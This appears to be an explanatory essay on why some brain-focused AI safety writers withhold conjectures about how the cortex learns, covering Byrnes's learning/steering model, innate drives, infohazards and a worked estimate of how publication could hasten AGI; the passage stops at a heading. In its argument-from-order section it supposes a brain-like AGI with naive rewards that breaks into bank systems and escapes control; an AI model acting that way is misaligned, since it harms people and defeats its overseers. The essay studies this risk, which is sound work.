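# Withholding ideas about how the cortex learns: publication restraint among AI safety writers on the brain

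## The cortex, innate drives and why the order of discovery matters

A few AI safety researchers who write about the brain publish freely on people's inborn drives but withhold their conjectures about how the cortex learns, because they fear a correct one would help someone build human-level AI sooner. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, and Seth Herd, a computational cognitive neuroscientist, have explained their reasons most fully. Those reasons depend on a picture of the brain that is mostly Byrnes's and on a view about which parts of the brain people should understand first.

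The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, where many neuroscientists think people learn most of what they know and most of their ways of reasoning. The phrase "cortical learning algorithm" refers to the rules by which the cortex changes with experience, whatever they turn out to be, and not to anything a particular person has learned. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes writes about one possible kind, brain-like AGI, which would learn and reason by principles similar to the brain's, whether its builders copied those principles or found them independently. He thinks it would probably kill everyone and does not want anyone to build it. He compares his work to preparing for earthquakes.

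### The two subsystems

Byrnes set out this picture in a series of posts first published in 2022 and revised several times since. He sorts brain regions by whether they start life producing useless output and become useful only by learning. He thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume does, and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The cortex and the striatum, a group of structures beneath it, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, about another 10%. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, he calls the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and follows rules that the genes mostly fix.

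"Learning from scratch", his name for what the larger part does, is a narrower idea than the blank slate. The genes still supply the learning rules, the plan of connections between regions and many settings. But the newborn cortex lacks content, much as a neural network has a design but no knowledge before training.

According to Byrnes, if a human cortex and a squirrel cortex are both general learners of a similar type, one learns to handle people and the other to handle nuts because they receive different rewards. The Steering Subsystem sends signals upward that mark some outcomes as good and others as bad. A human brainstem might send a reward for gaining social status, and a squirrel's for burying nuts in the autumn. He admits that this is a simplification, but the same principle applies in machine learning, where one algorithm becomes good at chess or Go depending on which game earns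 it reward.

His example of the mouse shows why the Steering Subsystem needs its own senses. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem detector for such shapes that connects directly to a circuit that makes them run. The visual cortex could not do this job because it starts untrained, and a young mouse might die before its cortex learned what a diving bird looks like. Even in an adult, experience determines which cortical neurons represent an expanding dark shape, so genes cannot specify a connection to those neurons in advance. Brains therefore process vision twice, in the visual cortex and in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure.

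The same difficulty is worse for human motives, because people care about things that genes could not specify. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic magazine account of the theory, describes a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires and feels ashamed. Nothing in her brainstem represents "colleague" or "scientist". Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the Learning Subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, and so link inborn reactions to learned ideas. This part of the theory is conjecture, and he publishes it. In his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he tries to explain how compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice might work.

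Byrnes claims that every human motive, the wish for justice as much as hunger, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his summary of a recent revision of the series, he gives three reasons. The game-playing AI MuZero, with its reward fixed at zero, would act at random forever and would never take up a cause. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. A cortex that only predicts its inputs would learn what is true but not what ought to be. Only the rodent findings are direct evidence about brains, and it is a long step from a mouse that cares for its pups to a person who cares about justice.

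### The dispute over a uniform cortex

Neuroscientists disagree about this picture, and the most disputed part is the claim that the whole cortex runs one fairly uniform algorithm. On that view, the areas that handle vision, speech and planning use the same method with different inputs, connections and settings. Byrnes is confident that this is broadly right. He points out that the six-layered cortex that covers most of the human brain shades gradually into older, three-layered cortex, which one would expect if evolution had varied the settings of one algorithm, but not if the two ran unrelated algorithms. He also treats uniformity as evidence for learning from scratch, since he can see no other way for one method to end up doing such different jobs. Learning from scratch does not imply uniformity, however, because a cortex with thousands of distinct learning algorithms could still start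 with no content.

Asterisk describes uniformity as a popular idea in neuroscience and Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details". In a roundup in the summary of his revision, Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorists Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George as supporters of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He lists as opponents the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. He calls the roundup a caricature, and several placements are his guesses about what these people would say. Hawkins, probably the best-known advocate of a common cortical algorithm, allows for variation between regions and says the question is how much they share.

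Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view. In animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept shut, so that they have never seen anything, neurons in the visual cortex still respond to lines of particular orientations. These neurons seem to have content without experience. A defender can reply that retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open, might serve as practice data. Blocking the waves does disrupt the visual cortex badly, but this would also happen if the waves merely finished a layout that the genes had begun. The starting point of learning is also hard to define, because wiring and learning overlap in a growing brain.

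This dispute affects how much a single good idea could bring AGI nearer. If the cortex is uniform, whoever works out how one patch of it learns is well on the way to understanding all of it. If it is a collection of specialized devices, each discovery explains only one of them, and no single conjecture could bring AGI much nearer.

### Three kinds of drive

An innate drive here means an inborn signal that makes something rewarding or aversive in itself. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because debt is a learned concept, although the desire ultimately depends on innate drives. An engineer who built a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function, the part of the program that plays the role of innate drives, and could put anything in it. Byrnes sorts the things an engineer could put there into three kinds.

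| Kind | His examples | In people? | In a brain-like AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: what general intelligence needs | Curiosity; perhaps a pull towards human faces and speech | Yes | Yes |
| B: the other human drives | Compassion, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Usually, in varying strength | Only if someone learns how they work and persuades developers to include them |
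| C: anything else a programmer might invent | Raise a bank balance; design a better solar cell; do what the supervisor wants | No | Yes, by default |

Curiosity belongs under A because a learner that knows nothing needs a drive to explore. Byrnes suspects that developers could turn the drive off later, once the system had learned from experience that seeking information is useful.

The argument depends more on the line between A and B. If a mind needed compassion to be intelligent, every AGI would have some, and the order of discovery would hardly matter. Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't require compassion is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand other people, make elaborate plans and pass any ethics quiz without caring about the answers. He adds that people with autism or schizophrenia, and a well-known patient who lacks an amygdala and feels almost no negative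 social emotion, all have general intelligence despite widely differing social drives. This is good evidence that people can be intelligent with very different social drives, but weaker evidence that intelligence could develop without any, since Byrnes thinks sociopaths retain some.

The drives Byrnes fears are those of kind C. A programmer who wanted an AI to make money would naturally reward it when the bank balance rose. That would work until the system became clever enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's computers. Choosing a more benign goal does not solve the problem, because nobody yet knows how to write any reward that would reliably keep an AGI under control. Byrnes's list includes a drive to do what a supervisor wants, but he notes that no one knows how to implement it.

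### The argument from order

With these pieces in place, the case for caring which discovery comes first runs as follows.

1. The cortical learning algorithm and the social drives are separate parts of the brain's design, so researchers could work out the algorithm while the drives stayed obscure.
2. A team that understood the algorithm, and the rest of the Learning Subsystem with it, would need only drives of kind A to make an AGI, and these may be fairly easy. Machine-learning researchers have already studied curiosity at length, and a pull towards speech needs little more than software that can tell speech from other sounds.
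3. The team would still have to choose what to reward, and rewards of kind C are the obvious choice: they are easy to write and they produce what the team wants while the system is weak.
4. The result would be a capable system with motives unlike anyone's, which would try to escape control once it was able to.
5. If researchers understood the social drives first, or at the same time, developers would have a chance to build them in.
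6. Work that speeds up the understanding of the cortex, and does nothing for the understanding of the drives, therefore makes the bad order more likely.

The argument holds only if AGI is brain-like. As Asterisk notes, if large language models can reach general intelligence by a different route, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

The argument also depends on researchers being able to work out the cortex's learning algorithm before they understand the innate drives. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that understanding the brain well enough to build a brain-like AGI is far easier than understanding the brain, just as the procedure for training a neural network is comparatively simple even when the trained network is hard to understand. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take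 more or less time. The drives may be harder to understand. Asterisk cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, since a part of the brain that stores many specific instructions should be intricate. It also suggests that compassion may be hard to understand in time, and Byrnes accepts that the relevant circuits could be too messy to decipher before someone builds a dangerous system.

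Hawkins agrees with much of this picture but draws the opposite conclusion. According to Byrnes, Hawkins thinks a cortex by itself has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map, so reverse-engineering it is safe. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself, that any working AGI will have something in the steering role, and that the danger depends on what that is. I think this reply succeeds as long as the cortex and the steering part really are separate. People who believe in evolved modules challenge that assumption more than Hawkins does. If inborn structures in the cortex are part of what makes people considerate, then understanding the cortex would include understanding some of what makes them so, and it would be less bleak to learn how the cortex works before understanding the innate drives.

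Last, the drives have to be worth copying. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post in Byrnes's series, discusses his proposal that reverse-engineering them is one path to safe AGI. But his list of social instincts includes spite as well as compassion, and people with ordinary human instincts have run death camps. A developer would want to copy only some of these instincts, and whether kindness can be separated from the rest is an open question. Developers who understood the drives would also still have to choose to build them in.

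### Differential technological development and infohazards

The idea that the order of discovery matters predates its use in neuroscience. Two decades before Byrnes's series, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a ban on a commercially valuable technology will probably fail, but that people can still influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He named this approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. His examples include developing vaccines and sensors before biological weapons. Byrnes in effect applies the principle within a single science, treating the social drives as protective and the cortical algorithm as dangerous. Applying the principle requires a separate judgment about which technologies are protective.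 In the same passage, for example, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other threats.

Bostrom (2009) introduced the term "information hazard", shortened to "infohazard", in a draft of *Information Hazards*. It means the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some forum writers say "exfohazard" when the information is harmful only if outsiders learn it. The version published in 2011 distinguishes several ways the harm can spread. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics. For example, a well-prepared physicist may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb. A conjecture about the cortex would be an idea hazard if it were true. A false one would at worst waste a competitor's time, but its author usually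 cannot tell in advance whether it is true. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which somebody raises the risk merely by pointing to an idea that is already public. He warns that concealment can have the same effect, because a rival who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable.

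## What the writers withhold and what they publish

Byrnes acknowledged in 2020 that he had ideas about the cortex he did not intend to publish. He was then writing about neuroscience in his spare time and had posted *My computational framework for the brain*, which summarized his views in seven principles. It already divided the brain into "neocortex" and "subcortex", which he now calls the Learning and Steering Subsystems. A reader asked in the comments whether he should be publishing all of it.

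### The exchange of 2020

A reader who admired Byrnes's posts sent him a long list of mostly technical questions, the last of which asked whether he had thought about leaving parts of the research unpublished. Each new post made the reader slightly nervous, because safety research seemed to be in something of a race with work that makes AI more powerful. The reader worried that if Byrnes succeeded and published his results, he might bring AGI nearer.

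Byrnes replied that he had thought about it. He had some ideas about the "gory details" of the cortical algorithm that he had not seen in the literature, but he did not know whether they were correct or new. He was not planning to post them, and he didn't particularly care to pursue them either, for the reasons the reader had given.

Giving up a line of research is a stronger form of restraint than keeping quiet about it, because a researcher who only keeps quiet can still finish a theory and publish it later or share it privately. Byrnes described ideas that he had not pursued, so in 2020 he was probably withholding undeveloped guesses, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were good.

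He considered the posts he did publish mostly harmless because he thought his contribution to reverse-engineering the cortex was "epsilon", or negligible, compared with that of people who had worked on the problem full-time for decades. He hoped his contribution to safe AGI was larger, unless he was making things worse by spreading wrong ideas.

His view that his contribution was negligible is compatible with his decision to withhold details. The estimate covers what he had published, most of which he regarded as familiar, and the unpublished details were the part that might be new. He also said that he leaned towards an overabundance of caution. Whether the estimate was right depends on how many other people are close to the same ideas.

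He had already sent one post, which he did not identify, to a couple of people in the AI safety community before publishing it, and neither saw any problem with it. He had also been reassured that nobody had raised the subject until then, though he called this weak evidence, since readers might have felt it wasn't their place to raise it. He said he would welcome a review board if anyone wanted to set one up.

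The subject embarrassed him, and he wrote that it felt arrogant even to consider that "poorly-researched free-time blog posts" could advance the field. He could not tell whether his ideas were new and correct, already discovered by others, or wrong.

### Where Byrnes drew the line

In the same reply, Byrnes answered the reader's questions about how two parts of the cortex's algorithm might work, giving his best guess about each.

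One question was how the cortex settles on an interpretation of what is happening. In Byrnes's account, the cortex holds a large stock of generative models, which are small packages of predictions. A model for "purple" and a model for "jar" can combine into a model for "purple jar". A model for "bird" makes a model for "flying" more likely to become active, and vice versa. The cortex searches for a set of models that are consistent with one another and with incoming signals, and it favours models that have predicted well and models that predict more reward.

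The reader asked whether this meant belief propagation, a standard procedure for calculating probabilities in a network of linked variables. Byrnes answered that the cortex does something similar but not identical. As he understood it, belief propagation works on variables with two possible states, while a generative model is more complicated and can change over time. He said he got the idea, or at least the vocabulary for it, from Dileep George. For example, he suggested trying to imagine someone dancing while standing still, when one can feel the predictions conflict.

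The other question was about credit assignment, the problem of working out which of the many things a brain was doing deserves the credit when something goes well. Byrnes described it as a points system:

1. Each generative model in the frontal lobe carries a number of points, which stand for the reward it predicts.
2. The brain adds up the points of all the models that are active and so predicts how much reward is coming.
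3. If the reward is larger than predicted, every active model gains points. If it is smaller, every active model loses some.

He thought the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that include the striatum, probably do the record-keeping. His scheme is a loose version of temporal-difference learning, a well-known machine learning method.

Byrnes then suggested that the brain may do this slightly better than a typical artificial system. A chess player who plans six moves has a single model for the whole plan, and that model is still active when the plan succeeds. The model and the ideas that went into it therefore gain points immediately, whereas an ordinary learning program might have to pass the credit back one move at a time. A very cautious writer might have left out this claim that the cortex has an advantage over machines, but Byrnes published it with the warning that he hadn't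 thought about it much.

He was also willing to suggest a way to learn more about the cortical algorithm. When another commenter asked about features that all human languages might share, he replied that studying such features, if they exist, could help explain how the algorithm works, since languages have to suit the brain's data structures.

Byrnes did not state a rule in these comments, but the post itself suggests that he was willing to publish ideas that were already public. He opened it by saying that almost everything in it, and the opposite of almost everything in it, could be found in the literature. The idea that the cortex is uniform was not new to his readers either. *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020) cites earlier discussions on the forum LessWrong by Jacob Cannell, in 2015, and Alex Zhu.

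He claimed originality on only one point, about the drives. He had found nobody who treated how the subcortex steers the cortex as a problem that needed solving, and he called it the most important and time-sensitive problem in neuroscience. He published his thoughts on it at once, but when he thought he might have something new about the cortex, he kept it to himself. He therefore seems to have withheld only ideas that were both about the cortex and, as far as he knew, not in the literature.

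How well a writer can draw that line between new and familiar ideas depends on how well they know the literature. Byrnes was teaching himself neuroscience, and he later added corrections to the framework post and a warning about mistakes to the one on uniformity. A writer in that position can withhold something specialists already know, or publish something new thinking it is old. Combining familiar ideas, as a summary in seven principles does, can also produce a new one.

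Byrnes also saw little to lose by leaving the details out. He thought the steering mechanism was especially important to work on, and he knew of no large change to the cortical algorithm that would leave it working as well, although he was open to the possibility. The reader suspected that some features of the algorithm keep people from pursuing goals ruthlessly. If so, the details Byrnes withheld might have had some value for safety.

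His restraint was also conditional. The post already put the drives ahead of the cortex in the order of discovery, and Byrnes later added that the cortex should come second "if at all". A better understanding of steering might show that nobody could keep a brain-like AGI under control, and then safety researchers could argue against working on the cortex. But if it led to a solid plan for safe brain-like AGI, he thought they might try to speed up work on the cortex. On that reasoning, a good enough solution to steering would remove his main reason for silence.

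### His later policy

Byrnes developed his position further in a later comment, in reply to a proposal that researchers should call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it substantially improves real AI systems at scale.

He objected that ideas about the brain could fail that test and still be dangerous. A correct account of one part of the brain's algorithm might do nothing impressive until someone supplied the other parts. He compared this to inventing rocket fuel in a world with aeroplanes but no rockets. The fuel would be important progress, but it would not make any aeroplane faster. He thought the most hazardous AI work in the world was being done by theoretical neuroscientists in obscurity, on models with unremarkable performance.

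He also said that the danger of sharing an idea depends on who shares it and with whom. If the field needs some new insight before it can build transformative AI, somebody has probably proposed it already and failed to persuade anyone. A stranger who repeats the proposal on a forum does little harm even if it is right, because people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. A prominent researcher giving a conference keynote might do more harm, and so might someone who explains the idea unusually well or releases working code.

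In the same comment, Byrnes said that for any idea he would ask whether the people who build more powerful AI are likely to find and publish it anyway before AI becomes transformative. If so, it might make sense to withhold the idea and work on something else until they do, even if it has some use for safety. He noted that this is also a good policy if the idea turns out to be wrong, because the researcher has then wasted no time on it.

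Under this rule a researcher delays publishing an idea but may never need to keep it secret permanently. That is a change from 2020, when Byrnes did not say when he might take up his own ideas. The rule is less useful for an idea that nobody else is likely to find. Publishing such an idea could do the most harm, but waiting for someone else to publish it could mean waiting forever. Byrnes acknowledged that the right choice depends on many details. He also noted that his own research could mostly do without capability-relevant ideas, which makes waiting easier for him than for someone who works on the systems.

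He still writes about the cortex in outline. The 2026 revision he announced in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* keeps the large-scale picture of how the cortex learns, and he restated that picture briefly in *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025.

That review does not mention any withheld ideas. Byrnes reported that he had largely set neuroscience aside during the year because he expected diminishing returns from more of it and thought it was time to apply what he knew to the problem of controlling AGI. So the review isn't evidence either way on whether he is still withholding ideas about the cortex.

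### Full publication on the drives

Byrnes chooses to write openly about the innate drives. In the review, he imagines future builders of brain-like AGI using obvious reward functions that begin to fail as the system grows more capable. If the builders notice in time, they may search the literature for a reward function that works, and Byrnes wants them to find clear explanations and usable ideas there.

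Byrnes's writing on human social instincts has become steadily more specific. At the end of 2024 he posted the first sketch of his theory, which had taken him years. In 2025 he added hypotheses about how sexual attraction works and two long posts on social drives. One is about "Sympathy Reward", which he connects with compassion and its failure in dehumanization, and the other is about "Approval Reward", which he connects with enforcing norms and pursuing status. His plan for 2026 included pseudocode for reward functions, an outline detailed enough for an engineer to turn into a program. In July 2026 he posted notes on using human-like social drives to make AGI safe, the longest of his twenty LessWrong posts between December 2025 and August 2026.

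Byrnes wants to publish the same kind of fine detail about the drives that he refused to publish about the cortex. He and a helper also turned his introductory series into a 200-page document because some readers could not or would not cite blog posts. He published extracts from his neuroscience to-do list in case someone wanted to take up the questions he had dropped.

Byrnes has improved his work by sharing it. He thanks Herd, now his colleague at the Astera Institute, which funds them both, for finding a critical mistake in an early draft of the two posts on social drives. Because of it, he rethought and rewrote both posts completely. Others can't correct ideas that he has neither developed nor shown to anyone.

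### Herd's unpublished theory

Herd withheld a more developed idea, and for longer. He joined a doctoral programme in 1999 and worked in Randall O'Reilly's laboratory until 2022, building neural network models of how parts of the brain work together. In his forum profile, Herd writes that he has worried since around 2004 about how people might use this research to build AGI. He traces the worry to reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. He became increasingly reluctant to publish his full theories in case they sped up AI.

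The theory he withheld is about how billions of neurons working at the same time can produce thoughts one after another. It proposes that the neurons representing a thought keep firing until they run short of resources. The whole preceding pattern of activity then determines which neurons take over, so the brain moves from one thought to a related one. A long chain of these steps produces the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call System 2.

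Herd says he initially left the theory unpublished because it was too vague and did not fit the laboratory's funding. He says he decided only later not to publish it at all, so as not to hasten AGI. It is hard to know how much difference this concern made, since a vague theory without a grant might have gone unpublished anyway.

He did publish parts of his work on the same subject. In 2013 he was first author of a paper that used small computer models to show how brain systems could choose the next thought to suit a purpose, a process it called strategic cognitive sequencing. In 2021 he published a fuller account of how the brain makes decisions. He argues that picking the next thought is often a small decision, and that the brain makes it with circuits that are roughly a copy of the ones that choose movements. Neuroscientists like mechanisms and pay less attention to comprehensive theories,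 so he could work on the pieces and keep the overall account to himself.

Herd therefore drew his line almost the opposite way from Byrnes, publishing detailed models and withholding the broad outline, whereas Byrnes published the broad outline and withheld details. Each published the kind of thing he thought the field already had and withheld the kind he thought it lacked. So level of detail is a poor guide to whether an idea about the brain is relevant to AI capabilities, since a field may lack either a general account of its findings or the details of an account it already knows.

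They also withheld different things. Byrnes's ideas were about the cortical learning algorithm, whereas Herd's theory is about how activity moves from one thought to the next, which could happen in a brain that had stopped learning. Herd's laboratory, O'Reilly's group, published its work on learning. The group built its knowledge of the brain into the structure and learning rules of its models, and Herd collaborated on many of them. Some of these models learned by a biologically realistic variant of backpropagation, the method used to train most artificial neural networks.

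In June 2026 Herd described the theory publicly for the first time, in an overview of his research. He wrote that he no longer thinks it would have sped up brain-like AGI, because large language models have overtaken approaches based on the brain. He also called it plausible that a more brain-like design will eventually overtake language models. He thinks his theories may be about as close as anyone's to explaining how the brain does its most impressive thinking, though he admits that he is biased.

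He gave only a summary of a few paragraphs, which falls short of publishing the theory. In September 2026, three months later, his profile still included the sentence about his reluctance. He may not have updated the page, or he may still be reluctant to publish the full version.

Herd's restraint also never extended to language models. Since 2023 he has written openly about what language models lack compared with people, chiefly lasting memory and the ability to plan and to check their own thinking, and about how developers might supply it. He argues that safety researchers need to know what the first dangerous systems will look like. Some of this writing is plainly relevant to capabilities. In February 2026 he published a post arguing that human-like skills for noticing uncertainty and correcting errors would help make AI safe and would also make it more capable. He hoped the safety benefit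 would be larger. Both men publish capability-relevant material when they expect it to help safety more than it speeds up AI.

### Other cases, and the researchers who publish

Many people in AI safety have kept technical ideas private for fear of helping developers, but Byrnes and Herd are the only writers on the brain with a clear public record of giving this reason for withholding a particular set of ideas. They are colleagues, but neither was following an employer's policy when he began. Herd decided while working in an academic laboratory, and Byrnes described his decision in 2020, two years before Astera began to fund him.

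The true number may be higher, because someone who withholds an idea and never mentions it leaves no record. Byrnes's embarrassment suggests why people might not mention it, since a researcher who says an idea is too dangerous to publish is also claiming that it is important.

Researchers also omit things because they are unsure, short of time or writing for beginners, so counting every omission would inflate the number of withheld ideas. Byrnes, for example, is vague in one place about the cortex's neural architecture because, he says, the details are irrelevant to his argument. An omission can be identified as restraint only if the author says he feared the consequences of publishing.

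Most researchers with theories of the cortex publish them. In *Response to Blake Richards*, a reader asked Byrnes which neuroscientists he meant by those who think in terms of algorithms and work close to AI. Byrnes named Jeff Hawkins, Joshua Tenenbaum, Peter Dayan and O'Reilly, among others, along with every neuroscientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. George has published a detailed model of vision, which Byrnes cites as a worked example of the message passing he means. Herd withheld his theory while the head of his laboratory kept publishing models of the cortex.

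Hawkins's followers have been the most open, and they defend openness on safety grounds. The Thousand Brains Project is building an AI system called Monty from his theory of the cortex. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a post on the project's forum, Viviane Clay explains why the team releases its source code and training data under a permissive licence. The team also publishes its research meetings well before it has built what they discuss. Numenta, the company where Hawkins developed the theory, has promised not to enforce its patents on the underlying work.

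Clay gives two main arguments for openness. The first is that no well-meaning group could keep a powerful technology to itself for long, so it is better for everyone to understand it, find its faults and prepare defences. She adds that early publication gives policymakers a head start. The second is that openness would prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, and she sees no guarantee that a few owners would behave better than many.

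A forum member who wrote as "ash" was not persuaded. Ash had heard the same reasoning about face recognition, image generators and open language models, and thought they had led to adoption by the richest organizations, new kinds of fraud and lost careers. Ash thought software that controls robots would be worse, because ordinary people cannot get factories and supply chains even if the code is free. Clay accepted that open code would not solve every problem and that many uses would need hardware that most people don't have.

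Clay writes that the brain is a blueprint for intelligent machines, so someone will build them. Byrnes also expects someone to work out the cortical algorithm or reinvent something like it. Clay concludes that developing the technology in public is safest, because her main worry is who will control it. Byrnes worries that the machine itself will have the wrong motives, which free access to the code would not correct.

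## How a published idea could bring brain-like AGI forward

Byrnes and Herd kept ideas back because publishing them might bring AGI nearer. A conjecture about the brain can do that only if it is correct, others don't already know it, and someone able to build on it notices and uses it. The lack of the idea must also be what is holding up progress. If all of this holds, publication brings AGI forward by the time someone else would have taken to find the idea.

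One can write this chain as a product:

Expected acceleration = P(correct) × P(new) × P(used) × P(bottleneck) × years to rediscovery

Each P is a probability conditional on the ones before it. P(new), for example, is the chance that nobody else has the idea, given that it is correct. Perhaps half of the conjectures on a forum are new, but the share among the correct ones is probably lower, perhaps much lower, because researchers have had decades to find the good ideas. An author who used the general figure of one half would overestimate the danger. Conditioning on correctness raises P(used), since a correct idea is more likely to survive testing and so to find users.

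The last two factors are a simplification. Suppose that others would find the idea in five years, and that everything else a brain-like AGI needs will be ready in three. Publishing today then brings AGI forward by two years, from five years away to three. If everything else takes eight years, publishing gains nothing. It gains the full five years only if the rest is ready now, or if nobody can start on the rest without the idea. The product therefore tends to be too high. It also leaves out two effects that are hard to estimate. A published idea may prompt readers to have further ideas, and a wrong one may delay AGI by sending competitors in the wrong direction.

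### Two invented cases

These two cases are invented and are not estimates of anything Byrnes or Herd withheld. In the first, an amateur posts a rough guess about the cortex on a forum that few neuroscientists read. In the second, a specialist publishes a detailed theory on a question that few others are studying, and well-equipped laboratories read it.

| Factor | Amateur's guess | Specialist's theory | Ratio | Amateur's result if only this factor changed |
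|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(correct) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 days |
| P(new) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 days |
| P(used) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 days |
| P(bottleneck) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 days |
| Years to rediscovery | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 days |
| Expected acceleration | About 1 day | About 4 months | 120 | |

It takes all five factors together to turn one day into four months. The largest, use, turns one day into only five and a half days on its own. Someone who calls an idea dangerous only because it is probably right, or harmless only because it is probably known already, has considered only one of the five factors.

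These results are averages over very unequal outcomes. The amateur's one day comes from a chance of about 1 in 670 of bringing AGI forward by two years, and otherwise having no effect. The specialist's four months comes from a chance of about 1 in 14 of bringing it forward by five years. A person who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone may not find the amateur's figure negligible, especially if hundreds of people are making similar guesses.

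The probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the number of years to rediscovery has no upper limit, so an idea that nobody else would find for decades could make up for low probabilities on the other factors. Authors have the most influence over whether an idea is used, because they choose where to publish and how clearly to write. Novelty is the easiest factor to check, by reading earlier work.

### Whether the idea is correct and new

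In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on why he expects AI to advance very suddenly, Byrnes (2025) illustrates how rarely theories of the cortex succeed. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of neurons, and nobody knows how they work. Dozens of published theories disagree about what the layers do, and some come with simulations that he calls unimpressive toy models. If thirty theories truly excluded one another, at most one could be right, so each would have, on average, at most about a 3% chance of being right.

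Real theories overlap, however. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* proposes its own theory and lists four leading frameworks: predictive coding, hierarchical temporal memory, Bayesian inference and adaptive resonance theory. It classes all four as predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain works by predicting its input. A new conjecture may therefore be partly right, and the correct part might be enough to help a competitor. But most of these models, including the paper's own, cover only the sensory cortex, and the paper notes that the frontal cortex differs from it, so a correct account of how the cortex processes sensory input might not explain how it plans.

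Byrnes's record suggests that authors should expect to be wrong about details. When he reread *My computational framework for the brain* some years later, he stood by the large picture, including the uniform cortex. But he wrote that readers can safely assume he got something wrong wherever the word "reward" appears. He would also have dropped his account of how the cortex plans, since he had come to think the brain does something mostly different. In the 2020 discussion of whether he should publish, he said he had no working model of the brain's mechanisms and was groping towards one. The reader who had raised the question said the only way they knew to come up with hypotheses about the brain was to make themselves temporarily overconfident. An overconfident author would struggle to estimate P(correct).

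Authors can overestimate P(new) as well. In 2020 Byrnes asked readers to correct his one claim to originality, about how the lower brain steers the cortex, if they knew of earlier work. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, names two precursors. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed a computer model of how infants might learn to follow another person's gaze:

1. An inborn detector notices when one thing makes another move, and the infant's brain labels the likely mover a "hand".
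2. An inborn face detector draws attention to the eyes.
3. The brain assumes that eyes tend to look towards hands, and so learns to work out where a person is looking.

In 2016 Marblestone himself proposed that evolution had built many specific cost functions, which measure the error a learning system tries to reduce, and that these might train different parts of the cortex. Neither precursor contains all of Byrnes's theory, and Marblestone credits him with a remarkable synthesis. But both address the problem that Byrnes thought nobody had posed. He could more easily miss earlier work on the cortex, because far more people publish on it.

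### Whether anyone would use it

Some neuroscientists do take ideas from an AI safety forum, as the spread of Byrnes's division between learning and steering shows. Marblestone credits the division to Byrnes and builds a research programme on it. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use it to explain why the deep parts of the brain contain so many of its cell types. In their account, evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by copying the same few modules, but enlarges the steering subsystem by adding new, specialized types of cell, because each inborn drive or reflex needs its own circuit.

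Chen and Macosko cite Byrnes's introductory series where they propose the division. In their acknowledgements they thank him for "the inspiration for the subsystem concept", for extensive discussions and for help during the writing. They present the argument about how the number of cell types grows with the number of neurons as their own. Their preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, cites a 2025 version of the series.

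This evidence suggests that P(used) is well above zero for an author in Byrnes's position, but not that it is high for any particular idea. The two-part picture was already in his 2020 post, so it took more than five years to reach a paper by these two neuroscientists, and he helped it along with long conversations. Acknowledgements leave out the ideas that nobody took up, so they can't show how many failed for each that succeeded. Chen and Macosko also adopted the broad picture that Byrnes wanted people to adopt. They used it to think about evolution and disease, and concluded from it that AI developers should pay more attention to reward functions. A conjecture about the cortex would speed up AGI only if it reached somebody who wanted to turn it into software.

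How many people could use a published idea to build brain-like AGI depends on how much computing power it would take. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. He says this guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, and any of them might make use of a good idea. By contrast, only a few companies can test ideas about language models at full scale.

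A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay *Foom and Doom 1* thinks a new method would probably work first at enormous scale. The commenter expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. If so, the companies that already have such clusters would be the first to use a new idea.

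### Whether progress is waiting for it

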